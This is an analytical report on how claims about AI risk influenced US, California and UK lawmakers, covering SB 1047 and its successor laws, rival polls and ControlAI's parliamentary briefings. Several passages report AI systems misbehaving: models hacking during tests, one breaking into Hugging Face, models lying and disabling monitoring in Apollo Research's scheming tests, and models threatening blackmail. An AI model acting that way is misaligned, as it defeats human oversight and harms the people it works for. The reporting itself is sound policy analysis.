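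The parties had not agreed on a remedy by December. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reported that House Democrats planned investigations and new rules in response to hacks that AI models had carried out during testing. Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, lends some support to the Republican complaint. He argues that these incidents happened because of faulty test environments, which years-old security standards would have prevented, and not because the models outsmarted the companies. Even so, he suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents.

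### Rival explanations

In the three years between the forecast and the demonstration, lawmakers heard testimony on superintelligence (in June 2025), among many other things. ChatGPT became an ordinary tool, and voters grew more concerned about jobs and data centres. Members might have been just as alarmed in April 2026 if Anthropic had announced nothing. Their language is poor evidence that alarm had grown, since Hawley was already comparing AI to the atom bomb in May 2023, but they could now name things that had happened. Some practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey had also become less confident about control, which is consistent with an effect of Mythos, though they may have had other reasons.

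Anthropic also stood to gain from both claims. In May 2023 Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them", and Marcus warned that burdensome rules might keep out smaller rivals. In 2026 an announcement that a model was too dangerous for general release also advertised the model. Anthropic priced it for Glasswing participants at $25 per million units of text read and $125 per million written, and committed $100 million in usage credits, valued at its own prices.

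Self-interest is a better reason to doubt the 2023 forecast than the 2026 claim, because outsiders could test the 2026 claim. Anthropic later reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks had put more than five times the usual number of fixes into a release. This report also comes from Anthropic, but customers can count the fixes, and the flaws in secret government systems are harder still to explain as marketing. Anthropic's limited release also cost it sales. This evidence doesn't show how much the staging of a private demonstration added to Garbarino's alarm.

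Competition with China may explain more of the policy than either claim does. Altman told the senators in 2023 that an agency might slow American industry so much that China or somebody else made faster progress. Amodei used his forecast to argue for building faster as well as for testing. He told Hawley, who had just called for the American supply chain to separate from China's, that dangerous applications were two to three years away, while moving chip production to the United States would take five to seven. In his written testimony, Amodei acknowledged that strict testing standards could cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", which might be necessary. Russell, who had just visited Chinese laboratories, thought Americans had slightly overstated the threat from China, but nobody followed up.

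In 2026 people making the same argument could point to a working model. At the April roundtable Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs for the AI Policy Network, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms. Three days after Order 14409, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A member of Congress who believed the claim about Mythos could want either strict testing or a faster race, as with early dates for AGI.

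## California's frontier AI bills, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, cited Amodei's 2023 testimony in a footnote while defending California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have made companies test frontier AI models (the most capable of the day) for catastrophic abilities. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He signed a milder law on 29 September 2025 and two more in September 2026. Members of Congress left little evidence of whether a claim had influenced them, but Newsom had to sign or veto four related bills and gave reasons for his decisions.

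### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The reporting rule in Biden's executive order had used the same computing threshold. According to The American Prospect, no known model had cost that much by August 2024, so the bill would have applied mainly to systems that did not exist yet.

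Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan with tests for "critical harm". The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 it would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general, who could have sued.

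Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

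The bill's preamble made only a cautious capability claim, that future AI "may" have the potential to help create such weapons, and gave no dates. The bill's supporters made the claims about speed.

The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to FastDemocracy's record, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In August Wiener amended it after advice from industry, dropping a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a penalty for perjury, as Bustamante reports. The Assembly then passed it by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the changes by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the bill was weaker. Seven of the 40 senators had not voted in May, so at least one of the nine no votes in August came from a senator who had previously voted yes.

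### Hypothetical and demonstrable risks

On 7 August two letters made opposite claims about the evidence. One came from four professors, including Bengio and Russell, who had testified with Amodei in 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, accepted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but saw a real possibility that some catastrophic risks would emerge "within years, rather than decades". They also predicted that rejecting the bill would look like a mistake within a year, once companies had released the next generation of systems.

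The other letter came from Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and the senior member of her party on the House science committee. She called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She contrasted these with risks she called demonstrable, such as misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs, and wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Her more practical objection was that nobody yet had standard tests for deciding whether a model could cause critical harm, so companies would face liability under standards that did not exist.

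Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, denied that the bill was about existential risk. He wrote that, whatever people thought of "Terminator" scenarios, the bill addressed new pathogens and attacks on power grids and banks. He quoted an expert who had tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons and found that such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". Here he also cited Amodei's testimony and OpenAI's report on GPT-4. He answered the objection about missing standards by saying that the companies had already promised to run such tests, and that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never act.

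Lofgren wanted evidence of harm that had already happened, while Wiener offered as evidence an ability that testers had seen improve. The RAND and OpenAI trials of 2023 models supported Lofgren's position, but the bill was mostly about later models.

Lofgren's letter also repeated the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm, and applied it to a legislature. Wiener listed nine other bills on subjects such as deepfakes, automated decisions and watermarks, and counted about 30 AI bills still pending in that session. Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that September. SB 1047 got more attention than any of these bills, but it doesn't seem to have displaced them.

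AI companies disagreed about the bill. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto it, and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. Elon Musk endorsed it. After winning amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the burden was probably feasible "in light of the importance of averting catastrophic misuse", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Executives who made similar claims about danger therefore reached different conclusions about the bill.

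### The rival polls

Both sides also told lawmakers that the public agreed with them. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, ran several polls, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned one.

| Poll, 2024 | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| AIPI, early August | 65% | 25% | – |
| Chamber of Commerce, 9–12 August | 28% | 46% | 26% |
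| AIPI with a critic of the bill, 13–14 September | 62% | 25% | – |

AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the July poll, had 1,000 respondents. Its question described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It then gave both sides' arguments. Supporters feared that more powerful models would help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents feared red tape, harm to small developers and an exodus of companies, and accused supporters of "fear mongering".

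The Chamber's pollster gave respondents only one side of the argument over SB 1047. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), 1,005 likely voters first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would create a state agency to determine how AI models could be developed, and that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people thought such rules would drive companies and jobs away. They read nothing about safety tests, weapons or the $100 million threshold, which exempted nearly all startups. Wiener told The American Prospect that the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring".

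The Chamber emphasised a less popular part of the bill. In AIPI's July poll, 74% supported requiring safety measures for advanced models, but only 53% supported the new Frontier Model Division. Rosenblatt asked about the division and left out the safety measures. Wiener removed the division days after the Chamber's poll ended, so the poll's description of the bill was partly out of date when the Chamber publicised the result in late August.

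The September poll is the best of the four. Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of the bill, wrote the questions together with AIPI's director. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62% support among 1,018 likely voters, who had read an opposing argument that the bill would concentrate power in a few companies and harm open-source AI. Support was 34 points higher than in the Chamber's poll, and the 95% margin of error on that difference is

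1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,018 + 0.28 × 0.72 / 1,005) ≈ 0.041

or about 4 points. Chance therefore can't explain the gap. Nor can a change of opinion over the month, because AIPI had found 65% support at almost the same time as the Chamber's poll. The wording must account for most of it.

Opinions that change this much with the description are not firm, and AIPI's own figures also show this. In July, 59% said they supported the bill, but only 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it, and 38% weren't sure. Answers about who should regulate AI also changed with the wording. The Chamber found that voters preferred federal to state policy by 51% to 25%. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

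A lawmaker who sees only the percentage learns mainly how the poll's sponsor described the bill. Politico's California newsletter carried the Chamber's result before the Chamber had published the full question, and Wiener's office later cited "overwhelming, bipartisan support" without mentioning the Chamber's poll. Lawmakers could reasonably ask to see the wording and give more weight to a question that an opponent helped write. But even the joint poll measured opinion just after people read a balanced summary, and voters in a real campaign would also hear the Chamber's version.

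Based on the polls, lawmakers had little reason to fear voters whether they supported or opposed the bill. In July, 47% of AIPI's respondents said a representative's support for the bill would not affect their vote, 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that person, and 16% said it would make them less likely.

### The veto message

Newsom had said at a technology conference on 17 September that he worried the bill could have a "chilling effect" on AI development and that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024). Lofgren's letter used similar terms.

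Newsom gave more complicated reasons twelve days later in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

Newsom did not define the phrase. Read literally, it means measuring where AI's abilities are heading, which is a lower bar than showing harm that has already happened. Amodei's 2023 extrapolation was a rough version of such an analysis, as was the expert's remark about a year's improvement that Wiener had quoted. Elsewhere in the message, Newsom praised federal work on "demonstrable risks" and his own bills on "specific, known risks", which is much closer to Lofgren's standard. Supporters could not have told from the message how much evidence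 would be enough.

Newsom's other objections concerned the bill's design. He thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. The first objection supports covering more models, and the second supports covering fewer uses. They are compatible if the law should follow risk and not size, but Senator Scott Wiener had some reason to complain, in his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the veto message faulted the bill for going too far and not far enough. Wiener also called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

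Overriding the veto would have taken a two-thirds vote in each house. In the Assembly, that meant 54 of 80 members, six more than had voted for the bill.

### What the working group found

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a group of experts. The group's work was to include an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). It published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June.

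Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill but concluded that AI's abilities had improved rapidly since the veto. New models could reason through problems in many steps, and AI agents had begun to carry out tasks such as booking and shopping with little supervision. Evidence that AI could help novices with weapons, and that people might lose control of it, had grown even in the three months since the report's draft.

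Much of that evidence came from the companies. In February, OpenAI rated its newest system a medium risk for weapons, hacking and autonomy. Anthropic warned the same month that its next model might need stricter safeguards, and in May it applied them. Google reported that a model had passed its early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. The group also cited o3's result on the virology test. It cited research in which models had deceived their developers or noticed they were being tested, though it described these effects as benign so far.

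The professors' August 2024 prediction had therefore held up in one respect, since within ten months more capable systems had arrived and the companies themselves were reporting more danger. Neither development was evidence of harm, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that experts reading the same results still disagreed over whether large-scale harm was months or decades away.

The group's position was closer to Wiener's than to Lofgren's. It argued that good policy can draw on prediction, simulation and historical comparison as well as on observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. But it also partly supported Newsom's complaint about size. The newest models owed part of their ability to computing power used while answering rather than during training, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach a given level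 of performance with less training. A threshold based on training alone might therefore miss dangerous models. The group called such thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised lawmakers to make them easy to change.

### The laws Newsom signed

Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the report closely. His office quoted the report's finding of "concerning capability jumps" in making the case for the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) lists the law's main duties as publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets civil penalties for companies that break the rules.

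The 2026 laws concern outside checks on AI. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a voluntary system in which independent organisations assess AI models. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
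| Safety plan | Required | Required | Not covered |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not covered |
| Outside audits | Required every year from 2026 | Not required | Voluntary, with standards for auditors |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general | To the Office of Emergency Services | Not covered |

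### Why Newsom signed

The argument that new evidence led Newsom to sign SB 53 relies on his own account. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the experts' report a "roadmap" and wrote that SB 53 built on it, but he mentioned no particular AI ability or test result. He had already said in 2024 that AI's risks justified action, so his stated concern could not have increased much. If stronger evidence of danger had been his main reason for signing, he would probably not have accepted a weaker law than the one he had rejected. The report may have mattered more for its proposed remedies, which included transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

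SB 53's weaker terms explain more about why Newsom signed it. The bill drops the duties that the industry had fought hardest, including the ban on risky releases. But it keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Newsom had objected in 2024 to regulating by size, yet he signed a law that does so a year later, so that objection can't have been decisive. Cost to the industry probably was, although some large companies still disliked SB 53 enough to spend millions opposing it, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry."

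Federal AI policy had also changed. In the veto message, Newsom had pointed to safety guidance that a federal institute was preparing. By the time he signed SB 53, Trump had rescinded Biden's order, and Newsom cited the lack of national AI safety standards as a reason for California to offer a model. Congress had been just as inactive in 2024, so federal inaction alone can't explain why he moved from a veto to a signature, but there was less reason to wait for the federal government to act.

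Newsom signed the two audit bills on 9 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in and in the same week as the Anthropic researchers' extinction warning. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, Senator Jerry McNerney said that "just this week" people had learned of "real threats to humanity". The Senate had passed his bill in January, so the news can't have produced it and at most made it easier for Newsom to sign.

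The summer's events did not make the bill stronger either. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write safety standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the version Newsom signed does not. Company opposition may not be the reason. In July, Illinois enacted the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers, MLex (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic supported that law, arguing that their systems' growing abilities called for new standards, and also supported California's voluntary version.

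## Private briefings and emails to legislators

Lawmakers hear claims about AI in emails and private meetings. In 2021 researchers randomised the content of emails to US state legislators and found that stories got their attention about as well as expert information did. Since late 2024 ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has briefed British lawmakers individually, and about half of those briefed have signed its statement on the danger. ControlAI had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how many would have signed without a briefing.

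### An email experiment with 7,300 legislators

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). They randomly assigned each legislator one of six emails. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave neutral information with fact sheets. The researchers also varied the theme, focusing on either economic and geopolitical competition or AI's social and ethical effects. A control email gave only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website.

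They then recorded who clicked on a story or fact sheet, and who signed up for or attended a webinar that December. Legislators who received a story engaged 30% more than those who received the control email, and expert information did just as well. Neither theme did better than the other in either party.

The 30% is a relative increase, so its importance depends on how many people responded to the control email. If 10% did, a story would have raised the figure to 13%, or three more legislators in every hundred. The finding that stories and facts worked equally well is also less exact than it sounds. If a third of the legislators received each kind of email and about 13% responded, the smallest difference between the two that the study could reliably detect was

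2.8 × √(2 × 0.13 × 0.87 / 2,430) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 points, nearly as large as the whole effect of either. One kind could therefore have worked noticeably better without the study showing it.

Clicks also measure attention, not judgment. A legislator might open a story about a wrongful arrest and decide that the police were at fault, and in some offices an aide probably clicked instead. Stories can even reduce support for a policy. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that narrative messages could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

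The experiment ran a year before ChatGPT's release, and neither of its two themes covered how soon advanced AI might arrive or whether people could control it. Its 30% figure is therefore a poor guide to what an email about superintelligence would do today. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond, which suggests that novelty was part of the appeal, and AI is no longer novel. The experiment's method remains useful, because state legislators will respond to emails about AI and there are almost 14 times as many of them as members of Congress, enough for a proper randomised test.

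A different design can measure policy positions with far fewer people. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, where he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random. That produced about 300 pairs of a legislator and a briefed bill, and 900 pairs with no briefing. Each legislator had both briefed and unbriefed bills, so a general fondness for briefings can't explain a difference between the two groups. ControlAI's published results include no such test of AI briefings.

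In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to learn how a subject that both parties once approached in similar ways becomes partisan. Their study was not an experiment, so it can't show how any particular claim affects a legislator.

### What ControlAI's staff say worked

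Leticia García Martínez, a policy advisor at ControlAI, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that just over a third were MPs, just over a third were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Many of the meetings came from cold emails and persistent follow-up. About 80–85% of the parliamentarians knew AI mainly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT, and few had staff with time to research it.

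One in three of the lawmakers agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly. People had told the organisation at the outset that lawmakers would never back such a strongly worded statement.

García Martínez recommends naming the experts before making any argument. An advisor who opens by saying that AI could cause extinction has to prove it without any special authority. She quoted the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement instead and handed over the list of signatories, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the main AI companies. Some parliamentarians were surprised or uncomfortable to see that the people building the technology had signed it, and one noticed Bill Gates's name.

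This seems to conflict with evidence from the public. In the AI Impacts polls, an appeal to expert opinion moved people least, and conservatives in Engagious's July groups were unmoved by warnings from company heads. But unlike survey respondents, lawmakers who back a campaign must be able to explain why, as García Martínez notes, and citing a Nobel laureate is safer than defending a theory about machine goals. The experts' names may therefore have made it easier for lawmakers to sign without making them much more worried. Some parliamentarians also suspected that executives were exaggerating to attract investment. García Martínez answered that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to issue warnings.

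When the conversation turned to losing control of AI, García Martínez cited *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming* (2024), by Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers gave models a goal and then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models lied about what they had done or tried to disable their monitoring. García Martínez recommends a video of under two minutes that explains the results, and she often mentions an article about them in *The Times*. Like the Hugging Face break-in in the August script, this behavior had already happened, though only in a staged test.

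Her third approach was to compare AI with other dangerous industries. Regulators require evidence of safety before a bridge opens, a drug goes on sale or an aircraft carries passengers, and she argued that AI companies should have to provide it too. Lawmakers usually understood this without a technical background. Anyone who rejects the argument has to say either that those other rules are excessive or that AI is not comparable. Lofgren had made a serious case for the second answer in opposing SB 1047, because engineers agree on how to test a bridge but nobody had yet agreed on how to test an AI model for catastrophic abilities.

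García Martínez also showed lawmakers polls, including one by YouGov for ControlAI in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. She brought press articles too, which lawmakers often asked to keep.

### What got in the way

A parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She reports that this view was relatively common among people who had been disappointed by AI when they used it. Telling them that AGI will arrive in a particular year does not answer their doubts about what AI can do. She joked that a robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished pitch, and found that real examples of worrying behaviour helped, though only partly. She heard these doubts in 2024 and 2025, and they would be harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into a company.

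Other parliamentarians accepted that AI could be dangerous but did not see a need for a law. One said that if a company was building something unacceptably risky, "the board will stop it". García Martínez would reply by asking whether boards always prevent harm. Some were fatalistic, pointing out that governments had not even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. Others thought that an AI system could scheme only if it was conscious or evil.

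These are the recollections of someone whose job was to win signatures, and she does not report how often each argument was followed by a signature. She advises colleagues to keep about 80% of a pitch the same and experiment with the rest. If ControlAI chose the experimental part at random and recorded who signed, it could test its arguments in a small trial with almost no extra work.

### The count by 2026

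Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reported that by March the organisation had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and met more than 90 US congressional offices. About half of the British lawmakers it had briefed went on to support the campaign. By 5 May, 125 British lawmakers supported it, 93 in the Westminster parliament and 32 in the other legislatures.

Those May figures come from an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author published on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI commented on a draft, and they recommend giving ControlAI more money. They disclose all of this, but the evaluation is not independent.

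The estimated conversion rate was 48.5%, counting only people who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI. If that rate applied to all of the roughly 160 meetings, about 78 people signed after a briefing. That would leave about 47 who signed without a meeting or before one began, including an estimated 5 to 10 who signed after emails from constituents.

The rise from a third to nearly a half implies that lawmakers briefed later signed at a much higher rate. If 23 of the first 70 signed, then about 55 of the next 90 did, or roughly 60%. Some of those 55 may have been lawmakers from the first group who decided late. ControlAI's staff had also had more practice by then, and AI was in the news more. Colleagues' example may have mattered too, because signing a list of 100 names is less risky than signing a list of five. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) treats cues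 from other legislators as one of three main sources of policy information, alongside staff briefings and group discussion.

The evaluation compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found that ControlAI had recruited supporters unusually fast for an organisation with about three staff working on Parliament and no political contacts. It ranked close to the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union. But the evaluation counted peers and members of the smaller legislatures for ControlAI and only MPs for the People's Pledge. Counting only MPs for both campaigns changes the ranking.

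| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Time taken | All signatories per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (from 2024) | 125, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 94 | about 35 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | 87, all MPs | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill (from 2020) | 246, of whom 192 MPs | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law (from 2005) | 412, all MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

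ControlAI recruited MPs at about the same rate as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. This is still a good result for a new and strange-sounding cause. The other campaigns started with public sympathy, famous supporters or allies in Parliament. The Big Ask's MPs also had only to sign a parliamentary motion, which is an easy step for an MP.

### Who takes the meeting, and what a signature means

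ControlAI says it wrote to all British lawmakers. The Commons, the Lords and the three smaller legislatures together had more than 1,700 members, so fewer than one in ten had a briefing. Lawmakers who agree to spend 45 minutes on the dangers of AI are probably more worried or curious about it than those who ignore the email. The 48.5% applies only to lawmakers who had a briefing, and a briefing might well persuade far fewer of the rest.

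Several signatories had long been involved with AI. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Lord Clement-Jones, another supporter, had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years by January 2026. The briefing may have given such people an occasion to sign without changing their opinions.

Lawmakers can also sign the statement without believing that extinction is likely, because its first sentence only reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The signatory then claims that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its July 2024 promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Lgonza and the co-author rate this as a demanding request because it calls for specific and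 somewhat controversial regulation of a technically complex subject. For an MP of the governing Labour Party, though, asking ministers to keep an existing promise is mild dissent.

The statement gives no date for superintelligence and no probability of disaster, so we can't tell from its signatures whether a lawmaker's estimate of the risk rose. Kestin and Soares tried to show this kind of change at Harvard.

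A waiting list would provide the missing comparison. If 160 lawmakers accepted a briefing, ControlAI could brief a random 80 at once and the other 80 six months later. It could then count how many in each group had mentioned superintelligence in a speech or a written question before the second group's meetings. If 10% would have done so anyway, the smallest difference it could reliably detect would be

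2.8 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 80) ≈ 0.13

or 13 points. A briefing with a modest effect would go unnoticed, but one that persuaded half its audience to speak would not.

### What the signatories did afterwards

On 8 January 2026, after the signatures, the House of Lords debated the dangers of superintelligence at Lord Fairfax's request. Fairfax feared that Britain might have "only, say, five years" to act, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates.

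Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked the government to seek an international moratorium. He and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, thanked ControlAI for its help. Two items on García Martínez's list of memorable points from the briefings also came up in the House: Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work, and the idea that AI is "grown, not built". According to the Parallel Parliament record of the debate, Clement-Jones repeated the 3% figure and said that AI systems are grown through processes their creators cannot interpret. He could have picked up either point elsewhere, since Amodei made his remark on a podcast.

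Ten members spoke before the minister, and about half of them backed a moratorium or a ban. Most of the others also took the danger seriously but rejected the remedy:

- Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president.
- Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, had spoken to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute and concluded that nobody could enforce one. He asked the government to consult on regulating general-purpose AI, including the pros and cons of a law compelling companies to let the institute test their models.
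- Lord Markham, a Conservative, mentioned estimates of a 10% risk and called them significant. He worried more that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first, and argued against any moratorium that bound only one side.

Markham reasoned as the Pentagon did in arguing for racing. He accepted that superintelligence would be enormously powerful and concluded that the West must not fall behind. Tarassenko described how much experts disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, but his objection to a moratorium did not depend on the date. Several peers supported their warnings with examples of what AI had already done. Foster cited a Chinese cyberattack in which Anthropic's model had reportedly carried out 80% to 90% of the tasks by itself, and the Bishop of Hereford cited tests in which models had threatened to blackmail their programmers.

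The minister, Baroness Lloyd, promised no legislation. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Berger asked on 3 February when superintelligence would arrive, and Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human abilities by 2030. So ministers could repeat a short timeline in the Lords without changing policy.

In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. He drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) defines an emergency to include AI systems compromising networks, whether or not they act autonomously. Eleven other MPs co-sponsored the amendment, but about three-quarters or more of the MPs who signed ControlAI's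 statement did not. By 3 June the House had not considered it. On 16 June MPs rejected a different addition to the bill, on digital sovereignty, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. That vote gives some idea of the majority such proposals face.

Sobel went further on 8 September with a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. The bill, which ControlAI drafted according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, would create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel's PoliticsHome article about the plan follows the order García Martínez recommends, with Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads first, then the argument about uncontrollable, self-improving systems.

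Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to support the bill, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. A ban is a much larger request than the regulation in the campaign statement. If all of these people had signed that statement earlier, roughly three-quarters of ControlAI's Westminster supporters had gone on to back a ban. But the letter also followed the Hugging Face break-in and the Anthropic researchers' warnings, so this support can't be attributed to the briefings alone.

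The government declined to back the ban but was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Part of the difficulty is that ControlAI mostly briefs people who do not make government policy. Lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Some signatories can still influence ministers informally. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who signed the campaign statement, publicly argued for a ban in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, though he compared the danger with that of nuclear weapons, a subject he had worked on for years.

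### What members of Congress have said

There is no equivalent list of signatures for the US Congress, but a LessWrong post, *What Washington Says About AGI*, offers a rough substitute. For the post, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for every member's public statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored how seriously each member took AGI, how concerned they were about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. The exercise cost a few hundred dollars.

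About 20 of the 535 members of Congress took AGI seriously. The post names 21: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence. Six of the ten Republicans were concerned only or mostly with losing a race to China, compared with one of the ten Democrats. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if the United States fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison."

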